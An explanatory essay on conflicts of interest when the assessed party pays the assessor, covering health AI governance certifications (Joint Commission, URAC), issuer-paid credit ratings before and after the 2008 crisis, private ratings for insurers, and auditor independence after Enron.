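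The hospitals that might apply had a say in the requirements from the start. The Joint Commission surveyed the hospitals it accredits about what guidance they would find useful. CHAI then expanded the guidance into detailed playbooks with help from more than 100 healthcare organizations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, and the Joint Commission based the certificate on those playbooks. This probably made the requirements more practical, but it also gave future customers a chance to keep out anything they would find hard to meet, though there is no evidence that they did.

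The certificate covers five areas: governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. Unlike the guidance, it has no separate heading for reporting safety events. The guidance urged hospitals to report AI failures confidentially to an independent organization so that others could learn from them.

A hospital may have to show written rules on permitted and prohibited uses of AI, a plan for finding and reducing bias, and arrangements for training staff and informing patients, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). Under the guidance, hospitals should also ask vendors how they tested a product and whether they would validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. The hospital should then keep checking the tool, more often if it influences clinical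 decisions. Hospitals and their vendors therefore do the testing, and the Joint Commission checks that they have a process for it.

Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey system with 18 hospitals, announced on 29 July that it was the first to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification. Joel Klein, its chief digital and information officer, described the examination in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The Joint Commission used the "tracer" method from its hospital surveys. Its assessor picked one AI tool from the system's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor's contract, the data used to evaluate the tool and its risk rating. The assessor then questioned the people who used it. One emergency nurse explained that staff treat the tool's output as another data point, like a blood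 test result.

This is a better examination than a review of policies alone, because the hospital cannot prepare just one tool to show the assessor and the tools' users may contradict the paperwork. But the assessor chooses from a list that the hospital compiled, so a tool missing from the list will probably not be examined. Also, most of what is publicly known about the examination comes from an executive whose employer passed it.

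The Joint Commission charges applicants a fee based on their type and size, according to Healthcare Dive. Hackensack Meridian's certification took three weeks. The health system had used its governance framework for four years, so it may have been well prepared. The examination may also have been undemanding, and one successful case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### URAC's accreditation

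URAC accredits developers and users of AI, with separate requirements for each. Developers submit information on their training data, their testing before release and their handling of "drift", the decline in a model's performance as conditions change. They also show what they tell customers about a product's intended use and limits. Users show how they test and monitor tools, train staff and check that a product suits their patients. These details come from Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*.

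URAC's staff review the applicant's documents, may ask for more information twice, and then hold a "validation review" in person or by video. A committee of outside experts makes the decision without being told who the applicant is. The process usually takes four or five months and the award lasts three years, according to URAC's *Everything you need to know to help with your accreditation process*. URAC also checks some randomly chosen organizations halfway through the award's term, but tells them in advance.

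The reviewers are all nurses and pharmacists, so they are well placed to judge whether a clinic uses a tool sensibly. It is less clear whether they can judge a developer's account of how it trained and validated a model, although some committee members may have a background in technology.

URAC gave its first three AI accreditations to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx in August 2026. Raths reports in *First Organizations Earn URAC's AI Accreditation* that Guidehealth's AI helps connect patients with care programmes and supports nurses, while SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy, uses AI to run more efficiently. RediMinds is a consulting firm that builds AI for its own dispute-resolution business.

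RediMinds is the most informative of the three because we know something about what the review changed. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the firm wrote formal rules on "shadow AI", which means tools that employees use without approval. The firm also restricted the data that staff may enter into public language models and disclosed more about its use of AI. These changes are useful, especially for a firm that handles health information, but none of them concerns whether RediMinds' own tools give correct answers.

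URAC acknowledges this limit in a disclaimer on its programme page, saying that accreditation does not certify "AI system safety/effectiveness". But the same page offers accreditation as a way for organizations to show that their AI systems are safe. URAC's *Health Care AI*, a pitch to developers, lists faster sales through "third-party validation of safety and trustworthiness" among the benefits. A hospital that relied on this pitch would believe that URAC had checked the system's safety, though the disclaimer says accreditation does not certify it. URAC has a commercial reason not to correct this impression, since developers will pay more for a seal that buyers take as proof of safety.

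URAC's chief executive, Shawn Griffin, wrote in slides for a meeting of state insurance legislators that regulation sets the standard for safety and accreditation sets the standard for quality (Griffin, 2026). This division would work if a regulator examined every tool, but many hospital AI tools do not need FDA approval.

Governance reviews can still do some good. *Federal pushback on CHAI exposes rifts* (Moura, 2025) cites an August 2025 survey in which only 18% of health systems had mature governance structures and a comprehensive AI strategy. A hospital that does not know which tools it has, or who is responsible for them, is unlikely to notice when one starts to fail. Hospital accreditation offers some evidence on whether such outside inspection also leads to better care.

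### Do accredited hospitals do better?

American hospitals must meet federal safety conditions to be paid by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. To prove that they do, they can pay a private accreditor that Medicare recognizes, such as the Joint Commission, or have a state agency inspect them at no charge.

In a 2018 *BMJ* study, Miranda Lam, Ashish Jha and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspections. Using Medicare records for more than four million patients aged 65 and over, they looked at deaths and readmissions within 30 days for 15 common medical conditions and six common types of surgery. They also compared patients' ratings of their care.

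| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' summary rating (out of 5) | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in medical deaths did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, but the lower readmission rate for medical conditions did, as did the slightly better patient ratings at state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission had about the same death and readmission rates as those that used other private accreditors.

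The study suggests that private accreditation brings little or no advantage over a free public inspection. It was observational, however, and state-inspected hospitals are often small and rural, a kind of difference that statistical adjustment cannot fully remove. It also had no group of uninspected hospitals, so it does not show that inspection is useless. The finding is still a reason for caution about the AI certificates, which rely on similar methods and have no outcome data yet.

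### Selling advice and a verdict

Several hospital accreditors also sell consulting to the hospitals they accredit, either directly or through affiliates, as the Joint Commission does through Joint Commission Resources. This creates a self-review problem, because an accreditor may assess work that it or its affiliate advised on.

If an accreditor's consultants write a hospital's policy for monitoring AI and a surveyor from the same organization assesses it a year later, marking the policy down would mean telling a client that it had paid for bad advice. The accreditor would also have a stronger financial interest in keeping the hospital, since it could lose consulting fees as well as accreditation fees. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers of management systems from providing both services to the same client, and after the Enron scandal Congress limited the consulting that auditors can do for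 companies they audit.

In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, proposed barring healthcare accreditors from selling consulting to a facility before its first survey, in the 12 months before a repeat survey, or in response to a complaint. CMS also proposed barring accreditors' staff from taking part in surveys of facilities they had ties to. A hospital's accreditation can last three years, so under the proposal an accreditor could still sell it advice for up to two of those years. The proposal is weaker than the ISO rule, and it would probably not cover a voluntary AI certificate that a hospital buys separately.

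CMS had not finalized the proposal a year later. Medicare law generally gives the agency three years to finalize a rule, in this case until February 2027.

Accreditors defend the arrangement partly by pointing out that a separate business does the consulting. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined the Joint Commission's version in 2006. It found that the Joint Commission and its consulting business had kept a "firewall" since 1987 to stop staff from sharing information about individual hospitals, and had recently strengthened it, but that the two were closely linked through their governance and operations. A surveyor who does not know that a hospital bought advice has no reason to protect that advice, so a firewall deals with much of the self-review problem. It does not remove the parent organization's interest in both streams of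 income.

Accreditors also cite their expertise. People who inspect hundreds of hospitals know which mistakes are common, and a small hospital may have nowhere better to go for help. This is a good reason to share what inspectors learn, which they could do through published guidance or public courses, but a weaker reason to privately advise a hospital that the same organization will later judge.

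The lack of a public alternative is a stronger defence of private accreditation for AI than for hospitals in general. Medicare hospitals can choose a state inspection, and the *BMJ* results give them little reason to think they would do worse. No federal agency runs an equivalent inspection of how hospitals govern AI. Griffin told Fierce Healthcare that URAC had seen no need for an AI programme while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force. When President Trump rescinded it, URAC's reaction was "Well, who is looking out for the patients here?" The lack of a public inspection justifies private accreditors, but it doesn't justify letting them sell advice to the organizations they accredit.

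URAC seems to have kept more distance from consulting. It does not endorse outside consultants or allow them to attend validation reviews. It helps applicants apply by providing a guide to the standards, monthly webinars and a contact person for questions, but it does not sell this help separately.

### URAC's claim to neutrality

URAC presents itself as an independent body without a stake in AI. When the Trump administration attacked CHAI in October 2025, Griffin said that hospitals and vendors with money in AI have conflicts of interest that make it hard to police themselves, according to Moura. URAC does have an advantage, since it does not build AI and no hospital system with its own AI products owns it.

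The standards are less clearly separate from the industry. Raths reports that URAC's advisers on them included experts from Verily, Google's sister company in health technology; Aidoc, which sells AI for reading medical scans; Northwell Health, a hospital system; Pfizer; and AHIP, the health insurers' trade association. By Griffin's own reasoning, several of these organizations have a stake in how strict the standards are. URAC publishes drafts for comment before adopting them, which is a partial safeguard.

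Griffin defends the verdicts by saying that "Nobody can buy our accreditation", because the committee sees anonymized applications. Anonymity protects against committee members favouring famous or wealthy applicants. It also protects against them marking down competitors, which matters because members may work for organizations that URAC has accredited. But the staff who review applications and prepare the evidence still know who the applicants are, and URAC still has an interest in enough applicants succeeding for the programme to attract more.

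That interest is substantial because URAC depends on the organizations it examines. According to ProPublica's *Urac*, a summary of URAC's tax filings, URAC earned $22.6 million from its services in 2024 and received no donations. Its only other income, about $8.7 million, came from investments and the sale of assets. Two of the ten paid officers and employees named in the filing worked in sales.

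Other features of its finances make URAC harder to pressure. It keeps the fee if an applicant fails, so a refusal costs it nothing at first. It may lose money later, because accreditation expires after three years and a successful applicant is likely to pay again, while a rejected one may not return. URAC could also afford to lose any of its first AI clients, since it has nearly 50 accreditation and certification programmes and net assets of $80.5 million, about four years of spending at the 2024 rate.

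URAC is therefore better placed to be neutral than CHAI was, but it still uses the client-pays model. Buyers can check a vendor's claim of accreditation in URAC's online directory, but the directory lists only accredited organizations, so it doesn't show how often URAC rejects applicants.

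## Credit rating agencies paid by the issuers they rate

Credit rating agencies offer a better test of the client-pays model than the health AI certificates, which are too new for anyone to check whether applicants' fees have made the verdicts more lenient. The largest agencies have charged the borrowers they grade since the 1970s, and researchers can compare the grades with whether the borrowers repaid or defaulted.

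### What a rating is and why investors need one

An issuer is a company that borrows by selling bonds. A credit rating is a grade that gives an agency's opinion of how likely the issuer is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade from AAA, for an "extremely strong" capacity to repay, through AA, A, BBB and several lower grades to D, for a borrower already in default. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into three steps, or notches, such as BBB+, BBB and BBB−. Bonds at BBB− or above are "investment grade", and traders call the rest "junk". Moody's uses a similar scale.

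Many investors have to use ratings whether they trust them or not. American regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds in 1936, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began tying brokers' capital requirements to ratings from agencies it recognized. As a result, many pension funds and money market funds could hold only investment-grade bonds, and banks and insurers needed less capital for highly rated ones, according to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011).

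These rules gave investors a reason to want a high rating even if it was wrong. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, they also put pressure on the agencies, because many regulated buyers could not buy a security without a top rating.

### The switch to issuer fees

For most of the twentieth century, investors paid for ratings, usually by subscribing to printed manuals. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. One explanation, which Becker and Milbourn take from the economist Lawrence White, is that cheap photocopying let one subscriber supply many others, and agencies could not enforce the contracts that forbade it. Under the new issuer-pays model, anyone could see a rating for free, which is still one of the strongest arguments for it.

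Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, four years before S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the grades that the two agencies gave to the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. Moody's grades were higher while it alone charged issuers. After S&P began charging in July 1974, its grades rose to match Moody's. A general change in the economy cannot easily explain this, because it would have affected both agencies' grades for the same bond.

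The average rise in S&P's grades was about 20% of a rating category, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Grades rose only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade or probably paid higher fees.

A more charitable explanation is that S&P raised some grades because it knew more about the issuers. An issuer that pays an agency also tends to give it private information, and there is evidence that issuer-paid ratings became better predictors of default after the switch, relative to investor-paid ratings. Both explanations can be true, but better information does not obviously explain why the increase would depend on the size of the fee, unless the issuers that paid most also disclosed most.

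### Shopping without lying

The issuer-pays model can inflate ratings even when every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies examine the same security, and each forms an opinion equal to the truth plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the issuer sees all three opinions and publishes only the highest, the published opinion will be too high on average.

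The size of the inflation follows in three steps:

1. The difference between any two opinions has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The average size of the gap between them, ignoring its sign, is therefore 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ.
2. Three opinions have three such gaps. The two smaller gaps always add up to the largest, so together the three gaps equal twice the distance from the lowest opinion to the highest. That distance is therefore 3 × 1.13σ ÷ 2 on average, or about 1.69σ.
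3. Errors in either direction are equally likely, so the highest opinion is on average as far above the truth as the lowest is below it. Half of 1.69σ is about 0.85σ.

The published rating is thus too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. If the agencies' typical error is one notch, a bond that deserves BBB will on average get a rating most of a notch too high. The published rating is too low only when all three agencies err on the low side, which happens one time in eight. The inflation is 0.56 standard deviations with two agencies and 1.16 with five, so adding honest competitors inflates the published rating further.

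An investor who knew how many ratings an issuer had collected could adjust for the expected inflation in the published rating. But issuers had no general duty to disclose that number, and a rule that sets an insurer's capital requirement uses the published rating without adjustment.

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp published a fuller model of the same idea in 2009. In it, the agencies are unbiased, and the harm comes from investors who don't allow for the issuer's choice of rating. Ratings become more inflated as securities become more complex. Agencies nearly agree on a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by shopping for a rating, but agencies' opinions on a complicated one vary widely.

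Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro published a model in 2012 in which rating agencies can lie. Each agency weighs the fee for an inflated rating against the damage to its reputation if the security fails, and is more likely to inflate when more investors trust ratings without question. Becker and Milbourn point out that more competition makes the problem worse in both models.

The example exaggerates the effect for ordinary corporate bonds. Agencies use similar data and methods, so their errors overlap. More importantly, Moody's and S&P rate essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer cannot hide their ratings. The agencies can do this because public companies have to publish their accounts. The sellers of mortgage securities had no such duty and could avoid an unwanted rating by withholding the information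 an agency needed.

### Mortgage securities and the few banks that arranged them

A bank makes a mortgage security by pooling thousands of home loans and selling claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs losses from defaults first. The top tranche loses money only after the ones below it have lost everything, so it can be much safer than the loans themselves. Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) often repeated the process with the lower tranches of many mortgage securities, and most of each CDO again received an AAA rating. The method relies on defaults being fairly independent of one another, so it fails if house prices fall everywhere at once.

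The bank that assembled such a deal, known as the arranger, had far more control over the deal's rating than an ordinary borrower has over its own, because it could change the size of the tranches until the top one qualified for AAA. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how this worked for CDOs. Arrangers had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. The sale usually depended on getting a minimum rating for each tranche. The arranger and the agency could argue over the assumptions, and if they could not agree, the arranger could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency.

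Few banks underwrote subprime mortgage deals. In a sample of 642 deals that the SEC examined, 22 arrangers did all the underwriting, and 12 of them accounted for about 80% of the deals. A rating agency that annoyed a large arranger therefore risked losing dozens of deals, rather than the single fee it would lose with a corporate client. Both the fees at stake and the chance of losing them were high, which strengthened the incentive to shade ratings.

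The combined yearly revenue of the three largest agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from complex securities, according to a hearing statement from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

Some analysts knew that a rating decision could lose their firm business. The D&O Diary (2008), a legal blog, quotes an email from the SEC's 2008 examination of the agencies in which an analyst tried to find out whether "we will suffer any loss of business because of our decision". In another, an analyst complained that the firm's model missed half of a deal's risk and wrote that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that the firm had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang thought this seemed correct, since the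 evidence of mishandling was mainly a few embarrassing emails among the more than two million the SEC examined.

### What the ratings turned out to be worth

Griffin and Tang (2012) obtained data on 916 CDOs from one of the three big rating agencies, which they do not name. The data included the output of the agency's own model, so they could compare the share of each CDO that qualified for AAA under the model with the share that the agency rated AAA.

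The AAA share given by the model often differed from the actual one, and the correlation between them was 0.49 in the paper's 2009 version. The agency allowed a larger AAA share than its model did in 84% of cases, and on average these adjustments added 12.1 percentage points. They were largest where the model gave the smallest AAA shares. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest scores, the model put 42.6% of the deal at AAA and the agency added another 26.8 points. In the fifth with the highest scores, the adjustment was close to zero.

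An experienced analyst may have good reason to adjust a model's result, because the model can leave out things the analyst knows. But in the study, the likely legitimate reasons, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the deal, did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, which is the opposite of what good judgment should produce.

Griffin and Tang found a second problem, unrelated to adjustments. Until April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA. With both problems combined, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. In the 2009 version of their paper, they estimated the resulting overvaluation at about $86 billion for the whole sample.

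The study covers a single agency and cannot observe motives, so it does not prove that the agency raised grades to win business. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of CDOs that both Moody's and S&P rated, comes closer. It found that AAA tranches with two ratings defaulted more often than those with one, the opposite of what we would expect if issuers had simply picked the most generous opinion. The agencies also adjusted their own results upwards when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This suggests that they moved their opinions to match the competition, which is worse than the honest noise in the example above.

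The scale of the failure became clear in 2007. Moody's alone had rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs since 2000, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry. In its final report in 2011, the commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

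The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that S&P put 612 subprime securities on watch on 10 July 2007 and downgraded 498 of them two days later. Moody's downgraded 399 on 10 July. In the week just before and during these announcements, Moody's issued about 675 new mortgage ratings, nearly twice its recent weekly average. The subcommittee said this raised serious questions about whether the agencies had rushed ratings through to collect the fees. On one day in January 2008, S&P took action on more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. Banks, insurers and asset managers had written down about $520 billion by late 2008, according to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009).

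The agencies' main explanation was that almost nobody, including homeowners, banks and regulators, had foreseen the fall in house prices. This is partly right, because a model applied honestly with the usual assumptions would also have failed badly. But it does not explain why ratings were higher than an agency's own model and standards supported.

### Reputation and competition

The agencies' best general defence is that inflating ratings to win fees would be foolish, because their business depends on a reputation they would lose if their AAA bonds defaulted. In 2007 S&P told an equity analyst that reputation mattered more to it than revenue, and Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, made a similar claim. A 2003 study by Covitz and Harrison, cited by Becker and Milbourn, supported this view. It found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and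 S&P between 1997 and 2002.

Politicians and investors often argued that more competition would strengthen this discipline. Becker and Milbourn tested this by studying the growth of Fitch, a minor agency until a series of mergers. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its growth varied a lot between industries, so the researchers could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved where Fitch had become a serious rival and where it had not.

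Where Fitch's share was higher, the two older agencies gave higher grades, and those grades matched bond prices less well and were worse at predicting default. In one specification, junk-rated firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn attribute this to weaker reputational incentives. An agency's reputation is valuable because it brings future fees, and a new rival takes some of those fees away. The older agencies then have less to lose from an inaccurate rating and more reason to please their current clients. Ratings shopping is a less likely cause, because issuers could not suppress ratings from Moody's and S&P.

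One objection is that Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were already getting worse. To address this, Becker and Milbourn predicted Fitch's share of each industry from its 1995 level alone, and their result held. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), a re-examination in the *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Competition can also help: Becker and Milbourn mention research on insurance companies' ratings, where S&P's arrival as a second agency improved the information available. It is therefore uncertain how much competition harmed corporate ratings, but there is little evidence that it would cure the conflict of interest.

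### The remedies and the board that the SEC never created

Congress first gave the SEC authority over the agencies in the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, which created a registration system and let the SEC examine them. The SEC issued its first rules under the Act in June 2007, weeks before the mass downgrades.

Under stricter rules the SEC adopted in 2008, an agency may not rate a deal after recommending how to structure it to get a particular grade, and the people who rate a client may not negotiate its fee. These rules address self-review and some of the pressure on individual analysts, but not the agency's own interest in the fee. A further rule required arrangers to give other agencies the same data they gave the agency they hired, so that a rival could publish an unsolicited second opinion. But the rival would have had to work unpaid and risk offending the arrangers.

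Al Franken, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, proposed a more radical remedy. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for his amendment to what became the Dodd-Frank Act, according to HousingWire. It would have created a board under the SEC to choose which agency gave each structured security its first rating. The board would also have tracked the agencies' accuracy, as Fortune (2010) explained. Issuers would still have paid for the ratings, but an agency would no longer have won work by being lenient.

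The final Act replaced the amendment with section 939F, which required the SEC to study the idea first and then create Franken's system unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public and investors better. The Act set a deadline for the study but not for the decision.

The SEC's staff delivered the study in December 2012. They doubted that assignment would remove the conflict, because an issuer could still buy ratings from other agencies and keep shopping for favorable ones. They also worried that some agencies would decline to take part, or that the market would work much as before even if most joined. They recommended more discussion, and the SEC held a roundtable in May 2013. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* lists assignment, the rule on unsolicited ratings, and other alternatives to issuer-pays as its three topics. The SEC has not created a board since.

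The staff's first objection is weaker than it looks. An issuer could buy a second, more flattering rating, but it could not hide the assigned one, and a wide gap between the two would warn investors. In the example with three honest agencies, the assigned rating would be right on average, however many others the issuer collected. The objection is stronger for regulated investors, because if a capital rule accepts any recognized agency's rating, an insurer may use the higher one.

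The SEC staff had no evidence from a trial of assigning rating agencies to issuers, although economists had recently tested assignment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law made delay easy because the SEC could comply by continuing to study the question. Insurance Journal (2011) had already noted that Dodd-Frank did little to change who paid the agencies, and reported the Senate subcommittee's milder suggestion that the SEC rank agencies by accuracy.

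### The settlements

Later lawsuits cost the agencies more than any rule had. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia, which had accused it of misleading investors about mortgage securities and CDOs. S&P did not admit breaking the law, but it acknowledged in a statement of facts that it had considered the effect on its relations with issuers when deciding how to test and introduce updates to a model. In January 2017 Moody's settled similar claims for almost $864 million.

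Together the two firms paid about $2.2 billion, roughly a third of what the three largest agencies earned in 2007. They paid eight to ten years after the ratings, when many of the people who had earned bonuses from them had probably moved on. Such a penalty is large enough to matter to a company, but it is a weak deterrent for an analyst or manager who has to decide now whether to lose a client.

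In January 2015 S&P also agreed to pay about $77 million to the SEC and two states over its ratings of commercial mortgage securities. The SEC accused it of using looser criteria than it had disclosed, partly in 2011, well after the crisis. The settlement barred S&P from rating the largest type of these securities for a year. The payment was much smaller than in S&P's other 2015 settlement, over the crisis, but a suspension sends clients to competitors and so threatens the fees that led to the leniency.

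### When the investor pays

The last argument for issuer-pays is that none of the alternatives has a good record. If investors pay for ratings, either the public can't see them or investors who don't pay can copy them. Investors may also want a particular rating, because a downgrade loses money for those who own the bond and makes money for those who have bet against it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants, acting as raters, shifted their ratings towards the paying client's position. The bias shrank when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

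Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping inflates ratings but argues that they would not become more accurate if issuers stopped paying. The change would remove a reason for agencies to be lenient, but would not by itself give them a reason to be careful.

A much larger test of investor payment is now under way in private credit, meaning loans and bonds that do not trade on public markets. American life insurers have become major buyers. Many of these assets carry private letter ratings, which the agency discloses only to the party that pays and a few others. An insurer can use a private rating to satisfy its regulator just as it would a public one.

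Insurers have a strong reason to want high ratings on the bonds they hold, because a higher rating can reduce the capital they must hold and leave them more to invest or pay to their owners. A $100 million bond rated BBB requires about $1.5 million of capital, less than half of what it would require at BB+, two notches lower, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*.

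*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, uses a change in these capital rules to examine why insurers buy private ratings. In 2017 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the states' insurance rules, proposed a finer scale of capital charges that would raise charges much more for some insurers than for others. If insurers wanted private ratings only for confidentiality, as they claim, both groups should have adopted them at a similar rate, but the insurers facing larger increases adopted them more. Life insurers' holdings with private ratings grew tenfold to $478 billion in 2025, about 8% of their main investment accounts.

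The paper also found that between 2020 and 2025, privately rated bonds were about half a percentage point more likely to default than similar publicly rated bonds with the same grade, which is equivalent to one notch of ratings inflation. For investment-grade bonds, the difference was 1.3 points, or three notches. Investors seemed to be aware of at least part of the risk, since insurers earned about 1.26 percentage points more interest on newly bought bonds with private ratings. However, some of that premium was compensation for holding bonds that are hard to sell, and Drexler and Polacek warn that ignoring this would overstate the ratings inflation.

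Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School reached a similar result in June 2026. In their data, privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade. They estimated that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if private ratings matched performance. That is modest for the whole industry, but the study covered fairly calm years, and losses were below 1% in both groups. Exposure also varies by insurer. According to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*, privately rated assets make up 12% of American life insurers' portfolios on average but 36% at Everlake, which the investment firm Blackstone owns.

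The agencies dispute these findings. KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, two of the three agencies that issue most of the private ratings life insurers use, told The Royal Gazette that they apply the same methods to public and private ratings. Morningstar said the Columbia paper contained "egregious errors" and objected that it treated all agencies alike. The second objection is fair, because one lenient agency could produce the average result, and the data do not show which agency rated the assets that failed. KBRA's *Private Credit* also challenges the paper's method, though KBRA is defending its own product.

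The third of these agencies, Egan-Jones, built its reputation on ratings that investors paid for, and says it warned about Enron and Lehman Brothers before its larger rivals. *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that the firm issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is about 128 per analyst, or one every two working days. In March 2026 the SEC questioned whether the firm had the resources "to consistently produce credit ratings with integrity", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026).

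NAIC staff reported that private ratings of 109 securities were, on average, three notches higher than the grades the staff had given them earlier. The NAIC withdrew the report after the industry objected and has not published a new version. In August 2024 it gave its staff the power to challenge ratings they consider unreasonable. Drexler and Polacek give January 2026 as the start date for this power, while KBRA says it was delayed. The NAIC is also working on a process that could bar agencies with persistent problems.

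The SEC refused in August 2026 to let Egan-Jones rate asset-backed and government securities. As Egan-Jones (2026) pointed out the next day, the refusal did not affect its registration for corporate issuers or its recognition by the NAIC, so insurers can still use its private corporate ratings to calculate their capital requirements.

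## Company auditors after Enron and the board that inspects them

Listed companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, much as issuers choose and pay rating agencies. American reformers went further with auditors than with the agencies. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress restricted what auditors could sell to their clients and set up a board to inspect auditors' work. Congress still let companies choose their own auditors, so auditing is a good test of how far supervision can make up for the client-pays model.

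A company's managers prepare its financial statements, which report what it earned, owns and owes. The auditor collects evidence on whether the statements follow published accounting rules and contain no errors big enough to matter to an investor. Auditors confirm balances with banks, count inventory, test samples of transactions and question managers' estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. At larger listed companies they also give an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, the checks a company runs to keep errors out of its accounts. Auditors do not judge whether the company is a good investment.

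### Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had audited Enron since the 1980s. It also sold Enron consulting and did some of its internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, according to Shortform's *Arthur Andersen*.

Enron used partnerships run by its own finance chief, Andrew Fastow, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Andersen knew that Fastow was on both sides of these deals. Its accountants discussed the conflict, and how much Fastow earned from it, at a meeting in February 2001, according to internal documents described by Fox News (2015). They estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, decided that the risks were manageable and kept the client. A few weeks later, after Enron complained,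 Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron matters. Bass was an in-house expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting.

In October 2001 Enron reported a quarterly loss of $618 million and told analysts that it would cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in December. In 2002 a jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

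Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. A firm weighing only its own interests would not have risked its existence for them. But the Houston partners who ran the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did, and Andersen promoted staff who increased the Enron fees, according to Shortform. Andersen's case weakens the rating agencies' argument that concern for their reputation keeps them honest, because the whole firm bears the loss of reputation while a few people get most of the benefit from keeping the client.

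Andersen's consulting for Enron, which many people blamed, probably made things worse, but without it Andersen would still have had an audit worth $25 million a year to lose. Researchers later disagreed about whether companies that bought a lot of consulting from their auditors had less reliable accounts than companies that bought little.

### The new rules for auditors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. One of its titles covers auditor independence, and several of the rules in that title match failures at Enron.

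An auditor may no longer keep a client's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets, run its internal audit, or act as its manager, investment banker or lawyer. Tax advice and some other services remain legal if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. The ban mainly addresses self-review, though it also reduces the income an auditor would lose if a client left.

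The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both hand over the client after five years, but their firm can keep it indefinitely. Rotation limits how familiar the partners become with the client and how long one person's career can depend on it. That dependence was the weakness in the Houston office that audited Enron.

Under a cooling-off rule, a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. Enron had hired dozens of Andersen accountants, and its chief accounting officer was a former Andersen auditor.

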